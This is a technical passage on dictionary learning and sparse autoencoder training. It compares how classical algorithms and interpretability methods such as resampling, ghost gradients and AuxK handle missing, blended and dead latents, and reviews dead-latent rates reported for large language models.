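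In Schnass's main experiment, which used 192 atoms, S = 6 and 120,000 data vectors per iteration, a given pair of atoms occurs with opposite signs in only about 50 vectors. But about 7,000 vectors contain just one of the two, and each leaves a residual along φ₂ − φ₃. The residuals therefore clearly show the missing direction, but choosing an atom at random doesn't use them.

An atom fitted to these residuals becomes (φ₂ − φ₃)/√2. This is not a true atom either, but it and the blend span the same plane as φ₂ and φ₃. The two learned atoms compete for every vector that contains φ₂ or φ₃. Once one of them gets slightly more of φ₂ and the other slightly more of φ₃, the imbalance grows, and within a few iterations they rotate into the two true atoms.

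Pali and Schnass explain why simpler ways of using the residuals work less well. K-SVD picks the worst-represented vector, but in noisy data the largest residuals tend to belong to outliers, so the choice is effectively random. The largest principal component of the residuals avoids single outliers. But if several pairs of atoms are missing, it will probably mix the differences from several pairs, and this mixture competes less well with each blend than a single pair's difference would.

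Their procedure instead learns a small set of candidates alongside the dictionary:

1. Start with a few random candidates, five in the main experiment. Assign each residual to the candidate with the largest absolute inner product, add up each candidate's residuals with matching signs, and rescale the sums to unit length. This is ITKrM with a sparsity level of one. Each iteration does it five times, on a fifth of the data each time.
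2. Find the two most similar atoms in the dictionary. If their overlap exceeds a limit μ_max, merge them, weighting each by how often thresholding selected it. If both are good copies, the average is better than either. If one is still far from the true atom, it has a lower count and so contributes less.
3. Discard any candidate that overlaps too much with the remaining atoms.
4. Rank the other candidates by how many residuals they match closely, and put the best one in the free place.
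5. If there are still candidates left, use them to replace unused atoms.

In step 4, a match counts only if |γ · a| ≥ τ‖a‖, where γ is the candidate and τ = √(2 ln(2K)/d) in d dimensions. Without this threshold, useless candidates would score almost as well as useful ones, because most residuals are pure noise and every residual is assigned to some candidate. A noise residual passes with a probability of at most 1/K. In the main experiment, noise therefore adds at most about 625 to a candidate's count, while a useful candidate should get closer to 3,750.

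That experiment used random true atoms in 128 dimensions, with 5% of the data vectors replaced by noise. Schnass counted a true atom as found if some learned atom had an inner product of at least 0.99 with it, and averaged over 20 random starts. After 100 iterations, about 1% of the atoms were still missing without replacement, and about 0.1% with random replacement. With the learned candidates, ITKrM found every atom within 55 iterations at all three overlap limits (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9).

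One per cent of 192 atoms is about two, or one missing pair per run. A tenth of a per cent is about one missing pair in every ten runs, so random replacement also repaired most of the failures eventually. Learned candidates were faster and more reliable, and they allowed a stricter overlap limit. At a limit of 0.5, the algorithm replaced about 16 atoms per run, many more than could have already converged to duplicates. This did no harm with learned candidates, but random replacement did slightly worse at lower limits because it sometimes discarded an atom that was still converging to a missing one.

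The rule for unused atoms never took effect in these runs, so a count of dead atoms would have been zero throughout, even in the runs that missed atoms. Irofti's image experiments had many unused atoms, but with 512 atoms they provided only four patches per atom. Here, thresholding selected the average atom 3,750 times per iteration, and with that much noisy data it occasionally selects even a useless atom.

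### Learning the size of the dictionary

So far, ITKrM needs to know both the number of true atoms and the sparsity level. Schnass's adaptive version estimates both.

The algorithm starts with a sparsity level S of one. For each data vector, it counts the selected atoms whose weights are too large to be noise and the unselected atoms that match the residual too well to be noise. It then moves S by one toward the average count, rounded to a whole number. Starting low also saves time. When the data vectors contained four, six or eight atoms, ITKrM with learned candidates found the whole dictionary after about 30 iterations with S = 4 and about 75 with S = 8, though the atoms were a little less accurate with S = 4.

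Schnass splits replacement into separate steps for adding and removing atoms so that the dictionary's size can adapt. The algorithm adds a candidate if it closely matches enough residuals and does not overlap too much with existing atoms. It removes an atom when it merges that atom with a near-duplicate, or when the atom has had fewer than M reliable observations in each of the last few iterations. A reliable observation is a data vector on which the atom's weight is too large to be noise. New atoms get a grace period of several iterations because a difference such as φ₂ − φ₃ needs time to turn into a true atom.

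M has a large effect. Schnass tried M = 128, 621 and 1,242 observations per iteration of 120,000 vectors, starting from 128, 192 or 512 atoms. When data vectors contained six atoms on average, the algorithm found all 192 atoms in every case, though with M = 128 it also kept some false ones. With ten atoms per vector, M = 128 never produced the full dictionary. Starting from 512 atoms, it kept about 1.5 times too many and found only half of the true ones, although most of the others were near misses with inner products above 0.98. Thresholding is unreliable at this sparsity level, so the residuals still contained several true atoms. The candidates therefore became mixtures of many atoms, and thresholding picked these mixtures often enough to keep them above the minimum.

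A higher M removes such mixtures, but it also removes rare true atoms, as K-SVD's usage rule does. Schnass calculates that, with six atoms per vector, a perfectly learned atom gets at most about 3,266 reliable observations per iteration. Setting M = 621 would therefore delete any true atom that occurs less than a fifth as often as the average. The experiments could not show this loss because all their atoms were equally common.

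In real images, atoms are not used equally. Schnass trained the adaptive version on 62,001 patches from each of two standard test photographs, *Mandrill* and *Peppers*. In both dictionaries, the ten most used atoms had more than ten times as many reliable observations as the ten least used. Doubling M cut the *Mandrill* dictionary from about 106 atoms to 54 and the *Peppers* dictionary from 55 to 36, yet the reconstruction error hardly rose. This is good for compression, but it also means that the reconstruction error barely shows when a dictionary is incomplete, even if it has lost half its atoms, starting with the rarest. Schnass acknowledges that the method assumes equal use, and suggests weighting each observation by its squared weight so that an atom that occurs rarely but strongly can survive.

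The adaptive version failed badly in only one case, which looks like the easiest. Each data vector contained exactly one atom, and the initial dictionary was too small. Some learned atoms therefore had to be blends, and the residuals correctly indicated that the differences should be added. But the blend of φ₂ and φ₃ has an inner product of √((1 + θ)/2) with each of them, where θ = |φ₂ · φ₃|, while the difference has only √((1 − θ)/2). Since only one atom can be selected for each data vector, the blend is always chosen and the new atom is never used. Schnass suggests a second round of selection that takes the residual into account, so that the difference could also be selected.

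### Blends and dead latents in sparse autoencoders

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trap for sparse autoencoders. In its example, the model has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are equally common and never occur together. The autoencoder has two latents and no biases, and only one latent can fire per input. Latent 1 has the encoder row (1, 1) and the decoder column (½, ½). Latent 2's weights are all zero, and it is dead.

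Latent 1 fires with an activation of 1 on either feature and reconstructs both as (½, ½). The residuals are (½, −½) and (−½, ½), again along the difference between the two features. Gradient descent can't improve on this. The gradient for the decoder column is −2zr summed over the two inputs, which is zero because the residuals are opposite. The gradient for the encoder row contains the inner product of the decoder column with the residual, which is zero on both inputs. Latent 2 doesn't fire, so it has no gradient. The loss stays at 1, although two latents could represent both features perfectly.

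In Schnass's bad dictionaries, the spare atom duplicates another atom, whereas here the spare latent is dead. The residuals look the same in both cases, but counting dead latents would reveal a problem only in the second case.

A revived latent may not fire even if its new direction is good. Suppose latent 2's new encoder row follows the residual and has the same length as latent 1's, which makes it (1, −1). Both latents then have a pre-activation of 1 on the first feature, so they tie, and only one can be active. If the two features overlapped slightly, latent 2 would have the smaller pre-activation and wouldn't fire, as in Schnass's failed case. If two latents could be active per input, latent 2 would fire on the first feature and could start learning. This obstacle should matter less in autoencoders for language models, which usually allow dozens of active latents.

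Tang and colleagues offer a theorem to show that such traps are widespread. It concerns groupings of the features in which each group activates one latent and at least one group contains two or more features. If some encoder can produce such a grouping, the theorem implies that there is a partial minimum with the same grouping and a loss above zero. At a partial minimum, changing only the decoder can't lower the loss, and neither can changing only the encoder while preserving the grouping, but changing both together might. Tang and colleagues also use this framework to explain feature absorption, in which a latent for a broad concept stops firing on one of its special cases.

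The theorem is too strong as stated. The proof checks the encoder gradient only in the direction of the encoder row itself, and the two-feature example stops working once one feature is more common. Let M₁ and M₂ measure how common and how strong the two features are, and let latent 1 have the encoder row (w₁, w₂). The best decoder column for this row is proportional to (M₁w₁, M₂w₂), and the best encoder row for a given decoder column is proportional to that column. A latent that blends both features can meet both conditions only if M₁ = M₂. Otherwise, alternating between them moves the latent towards the more common feature until it represents that feature alone. The rarer feature then has no latent, and latent 2 is still dead. A blend can persist despite unequal frequencies if the features overlap, so the theorem describes a real problem, but not one that affects every grouping.

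The theory also assumes that features are independent and extremely sparse. If each of n features is active with probability p, Tang and colleagues require p ≤ 1/n so that they can approximate the loss as a sum over inputs with a single feature. The error of this approximation is at most n²p²C, where C is the largest squared reconstruction error on any input. At p = 1/n, this bound equals C, so it is almost uninformative. It becomes useful only when p is much smaller, and then most inputs contain no features at all. Leaving out the biases also matters, because dead latents can recover by themselves when the shared bias changes.

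### Signs of blending in language models

Other work suggests that autoencoders for language models do contain blends, though often for a different reason. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few latents mixes features that tend to occur together. The paper's toy model has two orthogonal features but only one latent. The latent learned the slightly more common feature correctly when the two were independent. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent also learned part of the second, at about a quarter of the strength, because this lowers the reconstruction error.

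Real models have no list of true features to compare with, so Chanin and colleagues tested what happens when an autoencoder gets more latents. They trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2 2B, then continued training each one both with 64 added latents and without them. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder column should have moved along the new latent's direction. They measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. The difference was largest in autoencoders with about 4,000 latents or fewer and shrank in larger ones, but was still above zero at 65,536 latents. Dead and duplicate latents leave an autoencoder with fewer useful latents than its nominal size, so they might make this mixing of features worse.

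Duplicates are harder to identify in sparse autoencoders than in Schnass's experiments. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports a test in which researchers inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Latents whose decoder columns had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every existing latent tended to improve the reconstruction. More similar ones tended to make it worse, because the combined dictionary represented the same information twice. But similar latents were not always copies. Sometimes two of them split a broader latent into more specific ones, and others resembled several of the smaller autoencoder's latents at once. Schnass's merging rule, whose adaptive version also used a limit of 0.7, would treat these as errors and could erase a useful distinction.

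Training can also discourage overlap between atoms. Schnass considered a penalty on coherence but decided against it, partly because of the computation required and partly because penalties tend to make optimisation harder. *C²R* (2026) applies a training constraint to language model autoencoders. With it, the average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour was significantly lower than in ordinary BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. This is useful against duplicates, but low overlap doesn't rule out blends. In Schnass's example, the blend of φ₂ and φ₃ hardly overlaps with any other learned atom, because φ₂ and φ₃ are missing from the dictionary.

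### Resampling and anchoring

Tang and colleagues tested whether resampling, which reinitialises dead latents, helps training escape from partial minima. They trained an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on layer 12 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each. The run in which they resampled dead latents after 5,000 steps ended with a lower loss than the run without resampling. This fits their interpretation that training escaped from a partial minimum, but the revived latents also add capacity, which would lower the loss anyway. They report only the loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether the revived latents matched any features or separated any blends.

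Their own method, feature anchoring, addresses a different problem. When there are more latents than features, many dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly, and some of them contain none of the true features. Anchoring narrows the choice by adding a penalty that pulls the first few encoder rows and decoder columns towards the directions of known features. The hope is that the remaining latents will then learn the other features.

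The main test used synthetic data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and autoencoders with 16,000 latents. The table shows the results for the features that were not anchors. A feature counts as recovered if its similarity to the closest encoder row is above 0.95.

| Autoencoder | Recovered, no anchors | Recovered, with anchors | Mean best match, no anchors | Mean best match, with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
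| ReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.205 | 0.246 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.237 | 0.333 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% | 0.982 | 0.985 |

The gains are small, and the sparsity level mattered more. Without anchors, a TopK autoencoder recovered every feature at k = 32 and 87% at k = 128. The theory also doesn't cover these data, because each feature was active on 1% of inputs, ten times the limit of 1/n. Tang and colleagues report that in separate runs, anchoring raised the ReLU autoencoder's recovery from 0 to 85.5% with the same number of features. That contradicts both the table and the mean best match of 0.292 they give for the same run. If 85.5% of the features had matches above 0.95, the mean would be at least 0.81.

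Anchoring seemed to help much more on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. The true features of these embeddings are unknown, so Tang and colleagues used the average embedding of each of 1,000 image classes instead, with 30 classes as anchors. Recovery in a TopK autoencoder rose from 0 to 24%, and the mean best match from 0.52 to 0.85. But they did not subtract the overall average from these class averages, so each one includes whatever all images have in common. A latent anchored to one class may therefore match several others without having learned anything specific to them.

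## How sparse autoencoder training revives dead latents

Replacing a dead latent's decoder column can revive the latent only if its encoder row also produces a large enough pre-activation. Some training procedures therefore overwrite both from time to time. Others add a term to the loss that gives dead latents a gradient at every step. Teams at Anthropic and OpenAI have found that better initialization keeps many latents from dying.

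### Resampling

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained ReLU autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and during training some latents stopped firing. Their remedy, resampling, works like this:

1. At a few points in training, find the latents that have not fired for a large number of steps.
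2. Compute the current loss on a large random sample of inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs at random, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale the input to unit length and make it the latent's decoder column.
5. Copy the same direction into the encoder row, at a fifth of the average length of the living latents' rows, and set the latent's encoder bias to zero.
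6. Clear the optimiser's running averages of past gradients for these weights, since they belong to the latent's old direction.

This is close to K-SVD's rule of replacing an unused atom with the worst-represented data vector. Step 5, which has no classical counterpart, makes the latent fire on the copied input, so the latent receives a gradient again. With a bias of zero, the latent also fires on every other input that has a positive inner product with the copy, which could be nearly half of them. The short encoder row keeps these extra activations small, and the sparsity penalty can then remove them.

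Resampling draws from many badly represented inputs, so a single outlier matters less than in K-SVD. But like K-SVD, it copies the whole input vector rather than the residual, so the new direction starts as a mixture of features.

Unlike K-SVD, resampling has no overlap rule, so two dead latents can be reset to nearly identical inputs, such as the same word in two similar sentences. Anthropic's team wrote in the April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, that large dictionaries trained with the 2023 setup often had many dead latents or many nearly identical ones. The team didn't attribute the near-copies to resampling, but nothing in the procedure prevents them.

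A latent that dies after the last round of resampling stays dead. The short encoder row also makes revival harder under TopK, because a pre-activation a fifth of the usual size will seldom be among the k largest. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, still uses a resampling rule with TopK, but the encoder rows in those autoencoders always equal the decoder columns, so a single reset changes both and the revived latent's row is as long as any other.

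### Ghost gradients

Resampling did not keep up as dictionaries grew. In the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn and Templeton reported that very large autoencoders could easily have more than half of their latents dead despite resampling. They proposed a replacement called ghost gradients, which counts a latent as dead after 2 million tokens without firing. Each training step then includes some extra work:

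1. Run the autoencoder as usual and compute the residual r.
2. Run it again with only the dead latents, using exp(aⱼ) as the activation of latent j instead of ReLU.
3. Scale the combined output of the dead latents to half the length of r. Call the result u.
4. Compute ‖r − u‖², rescale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total loss.

The exponential is positive and has a positive slope however negative the pre-activation is, so the gradient never vanishes completely. Write s for the scale factor in step 3 and κ for the one in step 4. The method treats both as constants when it computes gradients. For dead latent j, the gradients of the extra term are then

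decoder column: −2κs exp(aⱼ)(r − u)

pre-activation: −2κs exp(aⱼ) dⱼ · (r − u)

Gradient descent turns the latent's decoder column towards the part of the input that the autoencoder still fails to reconstruct. It also raises the latent's pre-activation if the column already points in that direction and lowers it otherwise.

Summed over all dead latents, the gradient for the pre-activations is −2κ u · (r − u). Because u is half as long as r, the overall push on the pre-activations is upwards only when the angle between u and r is below 60 degrees. Jermyn and Templeton expected the push to be mostly upwards, because u is shorter than r. But random decoder columns start out at nearly 90 degrees to the residual, so as a group they have to turn towards it before their pre-activations rise.

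In Anthropic's first experiments, ghost gradients left very few latents dead, and often none. The autoencoders also performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the computation, but Anthropic argued that this was often worthwhile, because training a smaller dictionary with no dead latents can take less computation than training a large one in which half the latents die.

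This assessment lasted about two months. In the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Conerly reported that a bug had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so the whole dictionary received ghost gradients for a while. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Conerly added that the large improvement had been on one-layer models, that early experiments on larger models showed little difference, and that the team did not really understand when or why the method helped. In the March issue, the team wrote that after other changes, including bug fixes, several earlier improvements no longer helped noticeably. The January and February notes on ghost gradients now refer readers to this change of view.

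The bug suggests that part of the benefit came from the first steps of training, before any latent had time to die. Another note in the February issue, by Templeton, Batson and Henighan, is consistent with this. They looked at latents that fired extremely rarely and took up most of the capacity of wide autoencoders. These latents' encoder rows all pointed in nearly the same direction, while their decoder columns looked random. They propose that these latents never found a useful decoder direction. Whenever such a latent fires, it adds error and incurs the sparsity penalty, so the gradient makes it fire less, and the penalty silences it before it has learned anything.

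### AuxK

AuxK, which Gao and colleagues developed for TopK autoencoders, is a simpler relative of ghost gradients. It flags a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. For each input, it takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, usually 512 of them, and uses them to reconstruct the residual:

r̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ, summed over the selected dead latents

loss = ‖r‖² + α‖r − r̂‖², with α = 1/32

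The number of selected latents, k_aux, is a power of two close to half the dimension of the activations. AuxK uses no exponential and can reuse the encoder pre-activations from the main pass, so it adds only about 10% to the compute. Gao and colleagues normalise the auxiliary error separately for each token because the size of the residual changes during training. At large scale, the term was very occasionally "not a number", and they set it to zero in those cases to keep the run from collapsing.

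For a selected dead latent, the gradients are

decoder column: −2α zⱼ(r − r̂)

encoder row: −2α (dⱼ · (r − r̂))(y − b)

These are the ordinary gradients with r − r̂ in place of r, so dead latents learn from what the live latents fail to reconstruct. Schnass's replacement candidates also learn from residuals, but each residual updates only one candidate, and a candidate must pass an overlap check before it enters the dictionary.

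AuxK lets hundreds of latents share each residual. GPT-2 small, one of the models Gao and colleagues used, has 768-dimensional activations. With freely chosen weights, 512 random directions in that space can account for about two thirds of the squared length of any vector. The encoder restricts the weights, but the calculation shows that the auxiliary loss could fall considerably even if no dead latent points along a missing feature. Sharing also keeps individual activations small, which makes revival harder because a dead latent must rank above living latents in the main pass. Because there is no coherence check, several dead latents can converge to the same direction.

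AuxK may be unable to revive some dead latents. If the implementation also sets negative pre-activations to zero in the auxiliary pass, a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input gets no gradient from the auxiliary loss. Pre-activations can be negative on every input when the autoencoder's input activations have a large mean.

Gao and colleagues combine AuxK with a tied start, in which each encoder row initially points in the same direction as its decoder column and the two then train separately. They tested these remedies on GPT-2 small, using an autoencoder with 2 million latents and k = 32. With neither remedy, up to 90% of the latents were dead. With AuxK, the tied start or both, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell. They credit most of the reduction to the combination.

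However, when Gao and colleagues trained ReLU and other autoencoders with older remedies instead of AuxK, these generally had as few dead latents as the TopK autoencoders, or fewer. For GPT-2 small, they resampled dead latents four times during training, and for the GPT-4 family, they gradually raised the sparsity penalty over the first 5% of training.

### Raising the pre-activations directly

Ghost gradients and AuxK both use the residual to tell a dead latent where to go. A cruder approach is to raise its pre-activation and let the ordinary gradients take over once it fires. The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) contains a training recipe for JumpReLU autoencoders that does this with a "pre-act loss":

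λ Σ max(0, θⱼ − aⱼ)‖dⱼ‖, summed over all latents, with λ = 3 × 10⁻⁶

The term is positive for every latent whose pre-activation aⱼ is below its threshold θⱼ. It includes the factor ‖dⱼ‖ because the recipe lets decoder columns have any length. Anthropic's printed formula has the latent's activation in place of aⱼ, which can't be right, because a dead latent's activation is always zero and the encoder would get no gradient. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses the same recipe and writes the formula with the pre-activation.

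The penalty's gradient with respect to aⱼ is −λ‖dⱼ‖ on every input where the latent is inactive. It doesn't depend on the residual, so a useless latent gets the same push as a useful one. The closest classical counterpart is the self-adjusting threshold in Földiák's network. Anthropic calls the penalty extremely helpful in reducing dead latents but gives no figures.

The penalty needs no dead window, because it also applies to live latents on every input where they don't fire. This sets a soft lower limit on how rarely a latent can fire. Suppose each needless firing produces an opposing gradient of 3‖dⱼ‖. The penalty and this gradient then balance when the latent fires needlessly on about one token in a million. That rate hardly matters for a feature that occurs on one token in a thousand, but for a feature that occurs on one in 10 million, most of the latent's activations would be needless.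 The true limit depends on how large the opposing gradient is in practice, which nobody seems to have measured.

The Kempner Institute's *Handling Dead Codes in SAEs* describes an even simpler version. It averages the pre-activations of the latents that never fired in the current batch and subtracts a small multiple of that average from the loss. The guide suggests a multiple between 0.0001 and 0.001 and warns that a larger one can produce spurious features. It also recommends checking that the revived latents are not just dense noise, and reducing the term to zero later in training. That reduction matters for rare features because the term treats a latent as dead after a single batch without firing. A healthy latent that fires once per million tokens does not fire in 99.6% of 4,096-token batches, so the term would push its pre-activations up in nearly every step.

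The small coefficients on the auxiliary terms in these methods probably have little effect on how fast a dead latent moves. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. If the auxiliary term is a latent's only source of gradient, halving the coefficient halves both the gradient and its recent size, so the step stays the same. The step does shrink if the gradient is so small that the constant Adam adds to avoid division by zero dominates. The coefficient also matters once the latent fires and receives gradient from the main loss too. This may partly explain why Gao and colleagues found training fairly insensitive to α and k_aux.

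The choice of revival method now seems to depend mainly on the activation function. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They used AuxK for BatchTopK and Anthropic's pre-activation penalty for JumpReLU. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch rather than on each input.

### Starting with living latents

By April 2024, Anthropic used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because less than 1% of latents, measured over 10 million inputs, were dead at the end of training, and neither method lowered the loss further. The new setup started each encoder row as a copy of its decoder column and raised the sparsity penalty from zero to full strength over the first 5% of training. The team made several other changes at the same time and did not test each one separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

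The gradient for the encoder row shows why a tied start should help. Early in training, the reconstruction is often poor, so the residual r is close to y − b. When latent j fires on an input, gradient descent changes its encoder row in proportion to (dⱼ · r)(y − b), which raises the pre-activation on that input if dⱼ · r is positive. With a tied start, the latent fires on inputs that point along its decoder column, so dⱼ · r is positive and the latent soon fires more strongly. If the encoder row and decoder column start in unrelated directions, dⱼ · r is negative about half the time, and the first steps make many latents less likely to fire.

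Before training, Anthropic's January 2025 recipe sets each latent's encoder bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/K of inputs, where K is the number of latents. With a million latents, each one initially fires on 1% of inputs, and about 10,000 are active on any one input. The team considers this initialization important for avoiding dead latents. The sparsity penalty then increases over all of training, not just the first 5%. This resembles the gradual increase Mairal and colleagues suggested for difficult classical dictionaries.

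A toy experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso supports moving from dense to sparse codes during training. Their data had 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. They trained one BatchTopK autoencoder that started with 20 active latents per input and one that started with 2. Both moved gradually to 11 active latents over 25,000 steps and stayed there for another 5,000. The autoencoder that started with too many active latents learned the correct features. The one that started with too few had many incorrect latents at the end, probably because its latents had already settled into mixtures of features. Starting with a weak sparsity penalty may therefore prevent mixed latents as well as dead ones.

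### Death rates in large dictionaries

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., May 2024) best illustrates how death rates grow with dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in 10 million tokens. The table compares their results with those of Gao and colleagues, who used the same window.

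| Language model | Latents | AuxK | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | No | About 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | No | About 35% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | No | About 65% |
| GPT-2 small | 2 million | No | Up to 90% |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | Yes | 7% |

The largest Claude dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only between four and five times as many living latents, about 12 million. In April, Anthropic had reported less than 1% dead latents for a setup it had used with dictionaries of up to several million latents, but on smaller language models. That low death rate did not carry over to the larger Claude dictionaries.

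The GPT-4 autoencoder had a far lower share of dead latents, 7%, but several differences could have contributed to the gap, including the language model, the activation function and the tied initialization. That 7% is still more than a million of its 16 million latents.

Part of the increase in dead latents with size may come from the fixed window. With k = 32, the average latent fires about 150 times in 10 million tokens in a dictionary of 2 million latents, but only about nine times in a dictionary of 34 million. Since firing rates vary widely, many more latents in the larger dictionary will fire less than once per window and be counted as dead even if they work properly. Larger dictionaries also tend to get less training per latent. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as the 0.6th power of the number of latents. They note that this can't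 continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually receive almost no gradient.

### Fewer dead latents, but no better retrieval

A low death rate matters only if the revived latents are useful. *Explanations that Transfer*, a 2026 study of medical search, is one of the few papers to report both death rates and task performance. Its autoencoders take text embeddings as input, with one vector per document or query, rather than a language model's token activations. The version for Google's Gemini embeddings has 9,216 latents, and AuxK treats a latent as dead if it has not activated during a full pass through the data.

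| k | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,713 (29.4%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| 128 | 1,296 (14.1%) | 184 (2.0%) |

The numbers are averages over three training runs. The runs with AuxK differed a lot (the 95% interval at k = 64 is 38 ± 116), so the higher count at k = 128 may be due to chance. The reduction is far too large to be explained that way.

AuxK did not improve retrieval. On the training collection, the autoencoders with AuxK ranked documents about as well as those without it at both sparsity levels. On five other medical collections, also tested at both sparsity levels, seven of the ten comparisons showed about the same results and three showed worse results with AuxK. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores fell from 39.6 to 33.1 on one collection at k = 64, and from 35.2 to 33.1 and from 79.1 to 76.8 on two others at k = 128. With only three runs per setting, one such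 drop could easily be a coincidence, but three drops and no gains are less likely to be.

A possible reason is that the revived latents learned details of the training collection that don't carry over to other texts. Reviving 2,700 latents enlarges the working dictionary by about 40%. With up to 256 active latents, the smallest dictionaries in the same study did at least as well as larger ones on every collection.

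## Latents that are dead before training begins

Simon and colleagues found that in many models, most latents are already dead before the first training step, whereas resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK all treat death as something that goes wrong during training. They trained TopK autoencoders on activations from language, vision, protein and genomic models. Almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. In ESM3, a language model for proteins, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Because the autoencoders all had the same architecture, dictionary size and sparsity, the cause had to lie in the activations.

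### A constant offset in the activations

In layers with high death rates, a few entries of the activation vector are large and nearly the same for every token. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An encoder weight of +0.01 on the large entry adds 10 to a latent's pre-activation on every input, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10. If the encoder row has unit length, the other entries together contribute a value with a standard deviation of only about 1, so a latent with the positive weight fires on every input and one with the negative weight never fires.

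More generally, let μ be the mean activation vector (here μ does not stand for coherence) and let σ be the vector of the entries' standard deviations. Before training, when the biases are zero, the pre-activation of latent j on activation vector y is

aⱼ = wⱼ · μ + wⱼ · (y − μ)

The term wⱼ · μ, called the shift, is the same for every input. The term wⱼ · (y − μ), the signal, depends on the input. The ratio

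γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

measures how strongly the shifts outweigh the signals.

### From γ to a death rate

Simon and colleagues derive the share of latents that are dead at the start from γ alone:

1. Each encoder row starts as a random unit vector in d dimensions. Its inner product with a fixed vector v is approximately normal, with mean zero and variance ‖v‖²/d. Across latents, the shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d.
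2. The average squared length of y − μ is ‖σ‖², so the signals have a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d.
3. Among N inputs, the largest signal is about C standard deviations above zero, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For N = 100,000, C is about 4.26.
4. If a latent's shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d, no input is likely to lift its pre-activation above zero.

The probability of such a shift is

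P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The dimension d cancels out. An offset in one entry with a mean of 1,000 has the same effect as an offset spread over ten entries with means of 316.

Under TopK, a latent must also rank among the k largest of K pre-activations on at least one input. When γ is large, the shifts almost completely determine the ranking, so nearly the same k latents win every time. To get in, a latent has to reach the shift that only k latents exceed, which is t‖μ‖/√d with t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/K). Using this bar instead of zero in step 4 gives

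P(dead by TopK) = Φ(t − C/γ)

This formula counts every latent that never enters the top k, including those that are dead by ReLU. For k = 64 and K = 8,192, t is about 2.42.

| γ | Dead by ReLU | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 34% | 98% |
| 20 | 42% | 99% |
| Limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The ReLU limit is 50% because half of all random encoder rows point away from the mean. The TopK formula is reliable only for γ above about 3, since at lower values the signals also affect the ranking.

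Counting dead latents over more data changes the result little. For the 10-million-token window that Gao and colleagues used, C is about 5.2, and the predicted share of latents dead by ReLU at γ = 5 falls only from 20% to 15%. A latent for a rare feature will fire if the window is long enough, but most of the latents that an offset keeps from firing will still not fire.

### The test on 454 layers

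On synthetic data with a controlled offset, the share of latents dead by ReLU closely followed the formula. Simon and colleagues then measured γ and the initial death rate for 454 model-layer combinations from 19 models. With no fitted parameters, the rank correlation between γ and the death rate was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK.

Before computing γ, they scaled every token's activation vector to the same length. A vector's length doesn't affect which latents rank highest on that token, but differences in length between vectors inflate σ. Without this step, the layers of DINOv3-7B, a vision model, showed a correlation of −0.61, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

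A rank correlation shows only that γ puts the layers in roughly the right order, so the predicted rates can still be inaccurate. In some layers of ESM3 and a related protein model, 5 to 15% fewer latents were dead by ReLU than the formula predicts. The signals in these layers have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In one ESM3 layer, a typical latent's largest signal was 8.0 standard deviations instead of 4.3, so some latents with strongly negative shifts still fired. Also, only 87 of the 454 combinations involve language models.

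### Why some latents recover and others do not

The shared bias b could remove the offset by itself, because the encoder subtracts b from every input. To see whether training achieves this, Simon and colleagues tracked dead latents through training, mainly on synthetic data.

Latents that were dead only because they missed the top k recovered quickly. The latents most aligned with μ fill the top k at first, but they soon learn to reconstruct μ. Their activations then shrink, which lowers the threshold for the others to enter. At γ = 20, most of the latents that started outside the top k recovered within about 200,000 steps, even with b frozen.

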